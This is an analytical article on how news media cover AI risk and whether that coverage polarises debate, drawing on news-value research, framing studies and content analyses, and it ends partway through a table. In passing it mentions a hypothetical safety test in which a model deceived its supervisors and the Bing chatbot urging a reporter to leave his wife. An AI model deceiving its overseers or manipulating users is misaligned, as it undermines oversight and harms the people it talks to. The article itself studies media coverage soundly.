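# Media coverage of AI risk and the polarisation of the AI debate

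## What is the claim that news coverage polarises the AI debate?

News coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) grew quickly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it soon drew criticism. A common complaint is that the coverage polarises debate because news outlets favour conflict and extreme predictions. Critics say this pushes coverage, and then public debate, towards two stories, one in which advanced AI kills everyone and one in which it frees everyone from work, illness and want, while positions in between get less attention.

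On 7 July 2023, the Guardian published *Five ways AI might destroy the world*, a set of interviews by the journalist Steve Rose. Its headline quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has long predicted human extinction from AI: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." The page linked to a companion article, *Five ways AI could improve the world*. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Rose later tweeted that the worst-case article had drawn five times as many readers as the best-case one.

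The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the polarisation claim bluntly in her Freethink essay, writing that the public hears that "AI will save us all, or AI will kill us all", though there are endless options between the two. She also takes a side in the debate. Her online list of work, *Publications*, includes a newsletter called *AI Panic* and a co-written report on "the AI technopanic", and much of the Freethink essay attacks the movements she holds responsible for the catastrophe story. But people with other commitments, including some journalists, make similar complaints. *VET* (Morris, 2026), a computer scientist's framework for sorting claims about AI, calls American public discourse on the subject polarised. *Hype vs. Doom* (Braun and Eckert) describes a workshop where journalists from German newsrooms discussed narratives that swing between technological salvation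 and dystopia.

### Four steps

The polarisation claim is a chain of four propositions, and each can be true or false:

1. Newsrooms select conflict and extremes when they decide what to report.
2. Coverage therefore clusters at two poles, catastrophe and utopia.
3. Readers change as a result, either in their own opinions or in what they believe about other people's.
4. Different reporting would prevent this.

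Evidence for one link in the claim is not evidence for the next. Journalists judge events by news values, criteria such as conflict, bad news, surprise and the involvement of powerful people. An editor can apply those criteria to every story about AI risk and still fill most of the paper's AI coverage with product launches. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found a mostly cautious tone in three leading US dailies. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* makes a different main criticism, that reporters follow industry sources too readily.

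Coverage can also lean heavily towards one extreme instead of splitting between two. Weiss-Blatt herself thinks that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones. Any split may also fade partly on its own. Felix Simon, then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Columbia Journalism Review in 2023 that news about a new technology tends to start with promises, then divide into visions of apocalypse and utopia, and after some months turn to more sober coverage of real effects.

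Readers may not be swayed by what they read, or they may have taken their extreme ideas from films. Even if the whole explanation of polarisation is correct, the proposed remedy of calmer articles can fail because, as Rose's figures suggest, few people may open them.

### Existential risk, frames and content analysis

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Usage varies, and Morris uses the term only for extinction. He separately discusses catastrophic risks, which would harm a great many people, often because someone misused a powerful system to build a weapon or commit a serious cybercrime. A researcher who combines the two categories when counting articles will find more "doom" than one who separates them.

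A frame is the choice of what to emphasise in a story. It suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it. Suppose a company announces a model that finds security holes in common software. One reporter writes about the engineers who can now repair them, another about a machine that nobody can control. Both stories may be accurate. In The Daily Beast's *Generative AI Isn’t Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster*, Weiss-Blatt called these frames "social progress" and "Frankenstein monster", and said they were the two that the media use most for AI. Sociologists use the word more broadly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) defines frames as the shared schemas by which people make sense of the world, and treats journalists as only one of the groups that compete to promote the frames they prefer.

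A conflict frame presents an issue as a fight between people or camps. A third reporter could cover the same security model by asking an enthusiast and an alarmed critic to denounce each other. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) is a clear example, and the rest of its headline describes the article as a who's who of "the global fight over the risks of AI". Conflict frames can also lead to false balance, which means giving two positions similar space when the evidence or expert opinion supports one far more than the other.

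To find out how common any of this is, researchers use content analysis, which means sorting a large number of news items into defined categories, by hand or by software, and counting them. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a study from the University of Málaga, analysed 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Software checked each headline for features that the researchers associated with anxiety about AI. These included AI as the subject of a verb that normally takes a human subject, words about the future or uncertainty, a question mark, and scenarios such as a machine uprising. The researchers then combined nine such features into a single score.

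Every content analysis depends on choices such as whether to read headlines or full articles. In September 2026 Axios published an explainer headlined *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), followed by "if the worst fears come true" in brackets. The article said "We're not there yet" and cited an international report's finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Researchers who read only the headline would probably classify the article as catastrophe coverage, but they might well not if they read the full text.

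### Polarised coverage and polarised people

Whether news coverage is polarised is a separate question from whether people are. Researchers distinguish three ways in which people can polarise. Suppose a hundred readers rate the danger of AI from 0 to 10, and nearly all of them answer 4, 5 or 6.

Issue polarisation occurs when people's opinions move towards opposite extremes, or when groups' average opinions move apart. If a hundred readers all answer 5 on a numerical scale, and later fifty answer 1 and fifty answer 9, they have polarised even though their average is still 5. Two political parties have also polarised if their averages both start at 5 and move to 3 and 7.

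Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides are. In this case, readers still answer 4, 5 or 6, but the more worried ones guess that the less worried would answer 1. They overestimate the gap, perhaps because the only unworried people they see in the news are investors who want no regulation.

Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. The readers who answer 6 might come to see those who answer 4 as dupes of the industry, and those who answer 4 might see the first group as members of a cult, even though the two groups disagree by only two points.

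Critics of the coverage sometimes confuse a uniform shift in opinion with all of these. If all hundred readers move from 5 to 8 after a month of frightening headlines, the news has had a large effect, and one could fairly object to it, but the readers have not polarised, because they still agree with each other.

### Where the two stories come from

Newsrooms did not invent the two stories. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a parallel fear:

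| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Control links the hopes in one column to the fears in the other. A machine that does the work gives its owner a life of ease, unless the owner loses any say over who is still needed. In a summary of a Cambridge lecture, Dihal says these hopes and fears are hard to separate because machines would need humanlike qualities to satisfy our hopes, and those qualities would also leave them free to refuse. On this account, a hopeful story about AI already contains most of the elements of a frightening one.

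This complicates the polarisation claim. If both stories were in circulation long before ChatGPT, a reporter on a deadline may use them because they are familiar, without any preference for conflict. Coverage would then cluster at two poles, but not for the reason the critics give. The typology is also broader than the slogans. Only the fear of uprising comes close to "AI will kill us all"; obsolescence is about jobs. People also disagree about which items are hopes and which are fears. *An Alien in the Newsroom* cites a survey of more than 5,000 people in which immortality, dominance and gratification, all classed as hopes, aroused a good deal of concern.

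### What the two-pole picture leaves out

An AFP story in Fortune (2025) traced forecasts "ranging from machine-delivered hyperabundance to human extinction" to the same belief, that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as capable as humans. A debate limited to catastrophe and utopia leaves out people who doubt this belief, and people who accept it but worry about something else.

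Morris includes some of them by classifying accounts of AI by their answers to three questions: whether the technology is good or bad, how well it works, and how fast progress, adoption and effects will come. The answers yield four common narratives.

| Narrative | Good or bad | How capable | How fast | An example that Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Very good | Very | Fast | Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
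| Doom | Very bad | Very | Fast | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Very bad | Barely | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to good | Moderately | Slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" |

Morris based these categories on selected examples rather than a count of articles, and one of them combines two separate views. Denial includes both the belief that AI does not work and concern about present harms, such as biased decisions about policing or hiring, or the concentration of money in a few companies. Morris shows that AI's record in programming and mathematics has made the belief harder to defend. The concern does not depend on that belief, since a system that works very well can still harm the people it is used on.

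Morris finds the view of AI as an ordinary technology the least extreme. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to change how people worked. Morris still thinks they are wrong about speed, and points to new mathematical results and to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model after the model found many critical security flaws. This disagreement is a useful warning about the polarisation claim, because a position can sit between two extremes, get less coverage than it deserves, and still be mistaken.

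No category covers cautious development, the view that companies should keep building advanced AI but with testing and safeguards because the danger is real. Yet this is a prominent position. Morris notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a priority, and their companies kept building AI.

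The news agency AFP did include a middle group in its guide to the debate, published on 15 September 2026. The guide, carried by the South African broadcaster eNCA as *Doomers and boosters* (2026), opens by describing a debate that has "hardened into warring camps -- and a cautious middle". AFP counts Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the doomers. It lists the investor Marc Andreessen, the former White House adviser David Sacks and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia as accelerationists, who want faster progress and oppose regulation. It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in the cautious middle.

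Several of these people fit their camps poorly. AFP classes Amodei as a doomer, but Morris cites his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as an example of Hype. AFP puts Altman, who runs OpenAI, in the middle, while Morris puts him in Hype. AFP lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun with the accelerationists because he dismisses existential danger, but the Fortune story includes him among the sceptics of the industry's grand predictions. Hinton has put the chance of disaster at 10, 20 or even 50 per cent and Yudkowsky puts it near 100, a large enough difference to support quite different policies. The Washington Post had already cautioned in a 2023 guide, reprinted as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, that the subgroups "can be fairly fluid".

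AFP's middle is also narrow. The guide describes big companies that, out of commercial caution, talk about safety, stay on good terms with Washington and avoid the wrong side of a political fight. It includes no critics of AI's present harms and no one who thinks AI is an ordinary technology. Journalists had noticed such people years before. Fortune (2023) counted "at least three extremes", and Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) separated those who fear the far future from those alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes now, though its title still described the debate as a war. Eleven days after AFP's guide, the American broadcaster NPR published its own, McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), which presented the argument as one among many competing voices, "not a clash between two opposing sides". The picture above the article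 showed Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher and a critic of AI's present harms, beside Amodei, Hinton and Sacks.

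## Why do newsrooms favour conflict and extreme predictions?

Critics of AI coverage believe that journalists choose stories partly for conflict or frightening predictions. Researchers have studied how journalists select news since the 1960s, mostly without considering AI, and their work supports part of this explanation. Newspapers prefer bad news to good, and political reporting contains a lot of conflict. The evidence that readers want conflict or fear is weaker. In a very large set of headline experiments, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks.

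### Lists of news values

*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) sets out the best-known theory of news values, a list of twelve factors that help an event become news. Galtung and Ruge compared the world to a huge number of radio stations broadcasting at once, and a news organisation to a listener turning the dial, and derived the factors by asking which signals would make the listener stop. Eight factors came from the psychology of perception, and Galtung and Ruge expected them to hold in any culture. For example, an event is more likely to become news if it is big, has one clear meaning, and is unexpected but still fits what people believe about the world. The other four, which they thought mattered at least in the rich north-west of the world, are that the event involves powerful countries, involves powerful people, can be attributed to named individuals, and has bad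 consequences.

One of the eight is about time. A daily newspaper most easily reports events that start and finish between two issues, such as a murder. Building a dam takes much longer, so the paper waits for the inauguration. This helps explain why so much news is bad, since raising a child takes years but a fatal accident takes only a moment. If the idea holds for AI, a lawsuit or a chatbot malfunction will make the news more easily than the slow spread of a useful tool through hospitals.

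Galtung and Ruge also proposed that the factors add up. An event gets one point for each of the twelve factors it has, and a higher score makes publication more likely. An event that lacks one factor can make up for it with another. For any two factors, the theory therefore predicts that a published event low on one will tend to be high on the other. For example, news that involves no individual people has to be more negative to be published. By this reasoning, an abstract article about the risks of advanced AI needs an alarming outcome more than a profile of an AI researcher does.

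Galtung and Ruge acknowledged that all this was a hypothesis about journalists. The proper test would have been to watch journalists at work, "and we have no such data", they wrote. They had 1,262 cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers, but no stories that the papers had left out to compare them with. A later critique, *International News*, objected that most tests of the theory neglected evidence from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. For example, if a newspaper prints a story with no bad news in it, a defender of the theory can say the paper chose it for its surprise or for a famous name.

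Galtung and Ruge ended by advising journalists to counteract all twelve factors, for instance by reporting more background and more positive events. According to Transcend Media Service's *Academic Who Defined News Principles, Galtung Says Journalists Are Too Negative* (2019), Galtung later complained that the media had misread a warning as a guide, telling the Constructive Institute that it was "a total misunderstanding".

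In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill, both former journalists, looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 lead stories from the news pages of the Sun, the Daily Mail and the Daily Telegraph, all published in March 1999. They found a reference to something negative in 454, a little over a third. They also found many stories that the old list could not explain, about pets, soap operas and the newspapers' own campaigns. So they proposed ten new news values: the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, bad news, good news, magnitude, relevance, follow-up and the newspaper's own agenda. They included conflict only as an example of bad news.

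Fifteen years later, in *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) tested their list on 711 lead stories that ten British newspapers had printed in November 2014. Bad news was the most common category, with 442 stories (62 per cent), followed by surprise with 345. Magnitude, meaning large numbers of people or a large potential impact, appeared in 165 stories, and good news in only 137 (19 per cent). They then expanded the list to fifteen by adding exclusivity, conflict, drama, arresting pictures or sound, and "shareability", the likelihood that people will share a story on social media. Because they had coded the stories with the old list, they did not count how many involved conflict, so the new list does not prove that conflict dominates the news.

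Both British studies are also limited by examining only printed stories, as Harcup and O'Neill acknowledged from the start. A researcher using this method cannot see which stories editors rejected, and can easily confuse the reasons for choosing a story with the way it was written. They noticed, for example, that newspapers wrote about NATO's bombing of Serbia in a very clear-cut way, although the events were far from clear-cut. Coding the stories also requires judgement. The Daily Mail presented Britain's new minimum wage as bad news for both employers and workers, but many people would have called it good news.

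These lists suggest that if news values alone determined coverage, newspapers would print many predictions of AI catastrophe, some of utopia and few of anything in between. A prediction that AI will cure most diseases is good news of great magnitude, which gives a newspaper reasons to print it. A prediction that AI will kill everyone has the same magnitude but is bad news, and bad news filled more than three times as many lead stories as good news in 2014. A forecast that AI will help some people and harm others over twenty years has less news value, because it has no single clear meaning and describes nothing that happens on a particular day.

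### How researchers measure conflict

Semetko and Valkenburg (2000), in *Framing European Politics*, did count conflict. They studied Dutch newspapers and television in May and June 1997, around a summit of European leaders in Amsterdam, and looked for five frames in more than 2,600 stories about politics, European integration, crime, drugs and immigration. Coders answered twenty yes-or-no questions about each story. Four of the questions concerned conflict, but the one about winners and losers did not fit well statistically with the rest, so the researchers dropped it. They kept these three:

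- Does the story reflect disagreement between parties, individuals, groups or countries?
- Does one of them reproach another?
- Does the story refer to two sides of the issue, or more than two?

A story's conflict score is the share of these questions answered yes. The average was 0.39, second to attribution of responsibility (0.50) and well ahead of economic consequences (0.18), human interest (0.17) and morality (0.02). A story could score a third or two thirds, so an average of 0.39 does not mean that 39 per cent of the stories were about conflict.

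Conflict was also more common in serious outlets than in sensationalist or light ones. The most serious newspaper, NRC Handelsblad, scored 0.49 for conflict, while the most sensationalist, De Telegraaf, scored 0.32. Hart van Nederland, a light television programme, scored 0.17. Serious outlets carry more politics, and Dutch politics, with its multi-party coalitions, provides plenty of disagreement to report.

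The questions themselves explain some of this. A calm article that sets out four expert views on AI regulation would score two thirds, with one yes for disagreement and another for presenting several sides, though critics of AI coverage would probably welcome more such articles. *Who's afraid of conflict?*, a study of election news, argues that conflict attracts attention but often also helps journalists meet their standards of critical and balanced reporting. A high conflict score is therefore poor evidence that a newspaper has reduced a debate to two extremes. To show that, researchers would have to record which positions the story included and how far apart they were.

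### From a report to a headline

Suppose an AI company publishes a 200-page safety report on a new model, and an editor has to decide whether it is news. If companies publish such reports regularly, another one is neither rare nor surprising. But if page 140 describes a test in which the model deceived its supervisors, that test may well become the whole story. If the report contains nothing odd, the editor can run a prediction instead. Harcup and O'Neill found that many lead stories were about issues, trends or speculation rather than an identifiable event. When a prominent scientist warns that such models could end humanity, the newspaper at least has an event from that day to report.

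The reporter then needs somebody to quote. Galtung and Ruge observed that one interview is enough for a story about a person, whereas a story about social forces takes many interviews and some data. Extreme forecasts are also easy to quote. "This could kill us all" fits into a headline more easily than "it depends on who deploys it and how quickly regulators react", which needs a paragraph of explanation. Companies and campaigners can supply quotable lines, and public relations staff study news values too. An article that quotes one enthusiast and one alarmed critic will look fair, but it may create false balance.

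Galtung and Ruge expected journalists to exaggerate whatever had made a story newsworthy, and to do so again at every stage between the event and the reader. For example, a reporter might write that a scientist considers extinction possible but unlikely. An editor might then move "extinction" to the first sentence, and the headline writer might have no room for "unlikely". This is a plausible account of how a careful article gets an alarming headline without anyone inventing anything, but Galtung and Ruge could not test it because they had no earlier drafts to compare with the printed versions.

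Newsrooms can see how many people click on each article. Harcup and O'Neill cite an analysis of the five largest Dutch newspapers and a study of more than 300 American editors, both of which found that clicks affected the choice of later stories. A popular article about killer AI could therefore lead to more like it. Social media might strengthen this effect, since *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* found that people post bad news more.

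But an editor who wanted only shares would not necessarily commission articles about doom. Harcup and O'Neill also examined 25 of the British news stories that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Entertainment was the most common news value, found in 17 stories, compared with 16 for surprise and 14 for bad news. Pictures of a frozen lighthouse in Michigan came top on Facebook, and an article about cooking treats for dogs came top on Twitter.

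Harcup and O'Neill describe research suggesting that news organisations are less likely to pursue stories that cost a lot to report, and more likely to use ready-made material such as press releases. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Freethink quotes, complained in 2024 that shallow or sensational stories in his field take fewer resources and often attract more readers.

Disagreement is also easier to cover for a reporter without technical training. To explain that the deception test on page 140 matters less than it seems, the reporter has to understand how the company ran it, or find an independent expert who does, perhaps by five o'clock. The reporter can cover a disagreement about the test just by calling the two people who disagree. This is a good argument, but none of these studies tests it by comparing trained AI reporters with untrained ones. Lack of expertise also cannot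 be the whole explanation for conflict in the news, because the most serious newspaper in the Dutch study had the most conflict.

### What readers click on

Ordinary traffic figures are a poor guide to what readers want. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) explain in *Linguistic effects on news headline success* that an article may do well because of its author, its picture or the time of day. Experiments avoid this problem by showing different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen visitors. Upworthy, an American website famous for clickbait, ran tens of thousands of such experiments between January 2013 and April 2015 and later gave the results to researchers.

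Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these experiments, with about 105,000 versions of headlines. They removed those in which the headline did not vary, which left 12,448 experiments and 53,699 headlines, and used software to count the positive and negative words in each headline. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent.

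The 2.3 per cent increase is relative to a low starting point. Visitors clicked on headlines 1.39 per cent of the times they saw them, on average, so one more negative word would raise this to about 1.42 per cent, or roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 showings. That is tiny for any one headline, but it might still matter to a large website, because the headlines in the analysis received about 2.8 million clicks altogether, and 2.3 per cent of that is some 64,000.

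The results for particular emotions give the critics less support. The researchers had predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sadness clearly did. Anger had no clear effect, and fear reduced clicks. When the share of fear words rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between headlines, the odds of a click fell by 0.7 per cent. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private. If so, a terrifying headline about AI might be shared widely even if few people read the article.

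Negative headlines also seem to attract people for reasons deeper than clickbait. Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) measured bodily reactions to video news in 17 countries and found stronger reactions to negative reports on average, but individuals differed widely and some hardly showed the pattern. An editor who assumes that everybody wants bad news will therefore misjudge part of the audience. In *There Is No News Like Bad News*, however, reading negative news did not significantly raise levels of the stress hormone cortisol in men or women, although women who had read it reacted more strongly to a stressful situation afterwards and remembered the news better.

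Neither the Upworthy experiments nor the 17-country study shows what readers want from AI news. The Upworthy headlines predate ChatGPT by years, and the topics that the researchers identified in them included entertainment, parenting and government, but not AI. The experiments also compared headlines for the same article, so they don't measure whether people would rather read about AI killing everyone or AI helping doctors. Moreover, a headline can use negative words without describing a conflict or making an extreme prediction. For example, "Hospital's AI system gave wrong doses" reports the kind of present harm that critics say gets too little attention.

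Journalists' accounts of their own traffic suggest a much larger effect than the experiments found. The Guardian's worst-case article about AI had five times as many readers as its best-case companion. If the Upworthy figures are any guide, negative wording alone could not produce so large a difference. The subject may have mattered much more than the wording, or the Guardian may have promoted the worst-case article more. Freethink cites another example, a Financial Times essay in which Ian Hogarth warned that "God-like AI" could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. According to Hogarth, it was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day. But nobody has listed the alarming AI articles that few people read, so these examples cannot show how reliably alarm attracts an audience.

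### What AI journalists told Weiss-Blatt

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI coverage and the writer of the Freethink essay, asked prominent AI journalists why the coverage had become so much darker than earlier reporting on social media. Some of their answers match the research on news values. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker told her that people pay more attention to negative things and are drawn to threatening news. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, was not surprised that negative scenarios got more clicks, but he also gave a more principled reason. He said that one of the main purposes of news is to hold companies to account, which reporters don't do by congratulating a company on its excellent AI.

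Other answers had little to do with newsrooms. Hutson thought AI differed from other technologies because it might act on its own and improve very quickly, whereas social media was "still just people being people". Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that AI's more extreme implications produced more extreme feelings, and saw the long-term worries as an extension of harms people could already observe. Will Knight of WIRED stressed how little anyone knew, and recalled Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once saying that anybody who claimed to know what AI would do was wrong. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica blamed science fiction for preparing everyone to expect machines to take over.

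These answers weaken the simplest version of the critics' explanation. If Hutson and Hao are right, AI coverage is dark partly because the subject is, and a newsroom with no interest in clicks would still publish frightening articles about it. Edwards's answer fits Galtung and Ruge's idea that journalists notice what they already expect to see. Weiss-Blatt chose which journalists to quote and didn't count how many gave each answer, so her essay doesn't show which explanation is most common among AI reporters. The journalists may also be wrong about their own motives, and few people would tell an interviewer that they wrote something frightening because their editor wanted traffic.

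### One chatbot, two headlines

In February 2023 the New York Times published a disturbing conversation between its journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. People came to know it as the story in which the chatbot, also called Sydney, tried to break up Roose's marriage. Suppose that one editor at a newspaper with such a transcript sends a reporter to find an angry critic, and then writes this headline: "'It could end us all': Microsoft under fire over chatbot that told reporter to leave his wife". A second editor writes: "Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife during a test conversation". Both headlines are invented. This is how they compare on the fifteen news values in Harcup and O'Neill's longer list:

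| News value | Conflict headline | Descriptive headline |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Yes, the paper has the transcript | Yes |
| Bad news | Yes | Partly: a product went wrong, but nobody died |
| Conflict | Yes, critic against company | No |
| Surprise | Yes | Yes |
| Audio-visuals | Yes, pictures of the messages | Yes |
| Shareability | Probably, because it makes people angry | Probably, because it makes people laugh |
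| Entertainment | A little | Yes |
| Drama | Yes: will Microsoft give in? | A little |
| Follow-up | Yes, the chatbot is already in the news | Yes |
| Power elite | Yes, Microsoft | Yes |
| Relevance | Yes, readers know the company | Yes |
| Magnitude | Yes, a threat to everyone | Only as an example of extreme behaviour |
| Celebrity | Only if the critic is famous | No |
| Good news | No | No |
| The organisation's agenda | Depends on the newspaper | Depends on the newspaper |

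The critic adds conflict, drama and magnitude, and makes the news more negative. But Harcup and O'Neill say that a story must generally meet only one of their requirements, though preferably more, and the descriptive headline clearly meets seven. News values explain very well why a newspaper would print this story, but not why it would need the critic, unless it was competing with other newspapers that had found one.

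The New York Times ran a front-page story headlined "Bing's Chatbot Drew Me In and Creeped Me Out". The headline describes one person's unsettling experience and doesn't mention a conflict or a threat to humanity. According to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, the story became one of the most-read in the newspaper's history. The headline was not the only reason, since the chatbot was new and the transcript was very strange.

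## How much AI coverage is about catastrophe or utopia?

Researchers have found that few articles on AI are about catastrophe. In a sample from 27 countries covering January 2022 to October 2024, about 3 per cent of articles on AI mentioned an existential risk. Worries about AI became more common in English-language coverage after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but far more of them are about jobs, fraud and misinformation than about extinction. There is less evidence on utopian coverage because most studies measure whether an article is positive, and a positive article may praise a hospital scanner without promising an end to illness.

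### Coverage before ChatGPT

For years, studies usually found that AI news was favourable. Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies and, according to the Reuters Institute, found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Economic framing treats AI mainly as a matter of products, investment and growth. *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Germany, similarly says that AI was a niche topic until the mid-2010s and that later coverage tended to be optimistic and to stress benefits.

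The choice of subject explains some of this. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* examined 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, most of them British. It classed 78 as hopeful, eight as balanced and four as negative, and all 17 articles about clinical prediction as hopeful. A reporter who covers a program that reads scans will usually write a hopeful article, and needs no opinion about the future of humanity to do so. AI coverage that consists largely of medical research and company announcements will be rated positive in almost any count, but it won't be utopian in the sense that critics mean.

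The older studies also overlap in their sources more than you might expect from their number. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) notes that the New York Times was the dominant source in six of the most comprehensive ones. Most people don't read the New York Times, yet a good part of what researchers knew about AI coverage in "the media" came from it and a few similar newspapers.

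### What changed after ChatGPT

Roe and Perkins (2023) were among the first to study coverage of ChatGPT. They analysed 671 British headlines from January to May of that year, according to Ryazanov and colleagues. The Reuters Institute reports that these headlines presented AI as a way to solve society's problems and also warned of imminent dangers. This is some of the best support for the polarisation claim, but it comes only from headlines, in one country, during the five months when the subject was newest.

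Ryazanov and colleagues used a larger sample and analysed more than headlines. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The articles covered equal periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Software labelled the kinds of situation described in each sentence about AI. In "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", for example, it would identify a warning, a speaker (the artists) and a topic. The researchers then compared how often labels related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime, occurred before and after the release.

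The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, though the paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose much less, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

These two figures help explain why people may have felt surrounded by alarming articles. Multiplying them shows that the 18 sites went from publishing about 50 articles a month with danger language to about 377, more than seven times as many. But articles without such language also increased, from about 82 a month to about 465. Readers who noticed a surge in worrying AI news in early 2023 were right, but they could still have been wrong to think it had crowded out other AI coverage.

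The researchers also read 400 of the danger sentences, 200 from each half. One annotator judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences from before the release and 64 per cent of those from after it. The other annotator's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. In the remaining sentences, AI was helping against some danger, or the risk was unclear or balanced by benefits. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to 28 per cent by one count and 30.5 per cent by the other. Some of those may well have been about extinction, but the category also includes any passing reference to "AI risks".

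Part of the shift may have come from a change in the mix of outlets. Only about 1 per cent of the Fox News articles in the sample, and 3.5 per cent of those from the aggregator MSN, date from before ChatGPT, and the five Indian sites had also published very little by then. Some of these outlets may always have had a darker style. Ryazanov and colleagues also mention signs that Google, which they used to find the articles, favours recent ones. That would exaggerate the growth in volume, though it wouldn't obviously affect the share of articles about danger.

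### Where existential risk ranks

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives a figure for catastrophe itself, which the evidence above does not. The researchers gathered 42,853 English-language articles that mentioned AI, from national news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, a language model, then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and summarised every negative effect in them. It found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the effects by hand to develop a list of categories, and the model sorted the rest.

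The table gives the six categories that the researchers thought the model recognised well enough to report. The last column, which is not in their paper, shows the number of articles in each category as a share of all 42,853 articles.

| Risk | What it includes | Share of articles reporting harm | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation, unstable markets | 50.6% | 19.3% |
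| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 12.5% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, loneliness, loss of creativity | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, abuse material, weapons instructions | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI acting against human interests | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Energy, water, mining | 1.9% | 0.7% |

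An article can appear in several rows. Economic harms, one part of the societal category, appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported harm, more than three times as many as mentioned existential risk. Allaham and colleagues conclude that the press seems more concerned with tangible present risks than with what public figures say about superintelligence.

The 7.2 per cent figure includes every article that mentions existential risk, so articles mainly about it must be rarer. Articles that reported harm contained nearly three harms on average. A long piece about chatbots in schools that ended with one sentence on extinction would count as much as an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Besides extinction, the category includes a loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. The model also put about 15 per cent of the harms in the hand-sorted sample into a plainly wrong category.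 Such errors could make the figure too high or too low, but correcting them is unlikely to show that existential risk is the main subject of AI news.

Similar coverage can look quite different when it is sorted into different categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) studied six countries over the same period, using seven risk categories from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Existential risk has no category of its own, so stories about extinction go under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with stories about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. That category appeared in 20 per cent of the American articles that reported harm. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 6.7 per cent of the North American ones. Quoting the 20 per cent as the amount of "AI safety"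 coverage would be accurate but would mislead most people.

### The choice of denominator

Percentages like these also depend on which set of articles the researcher divides by. Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles about AI in a year, in the same proportions as the 27-country study, so that 381 report a harm and 28 mention existential risk. Its editors like big subjects, so they put eight of the 28 existential-risk articles on the front page, along with 32 of the other 972. Existential risk is then mentioned in 2.8% of all the newspaper's AI articles but 20% of those on its front page.

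| Divided by | Existential risk | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | 28 | 1,000 | 2.8% |
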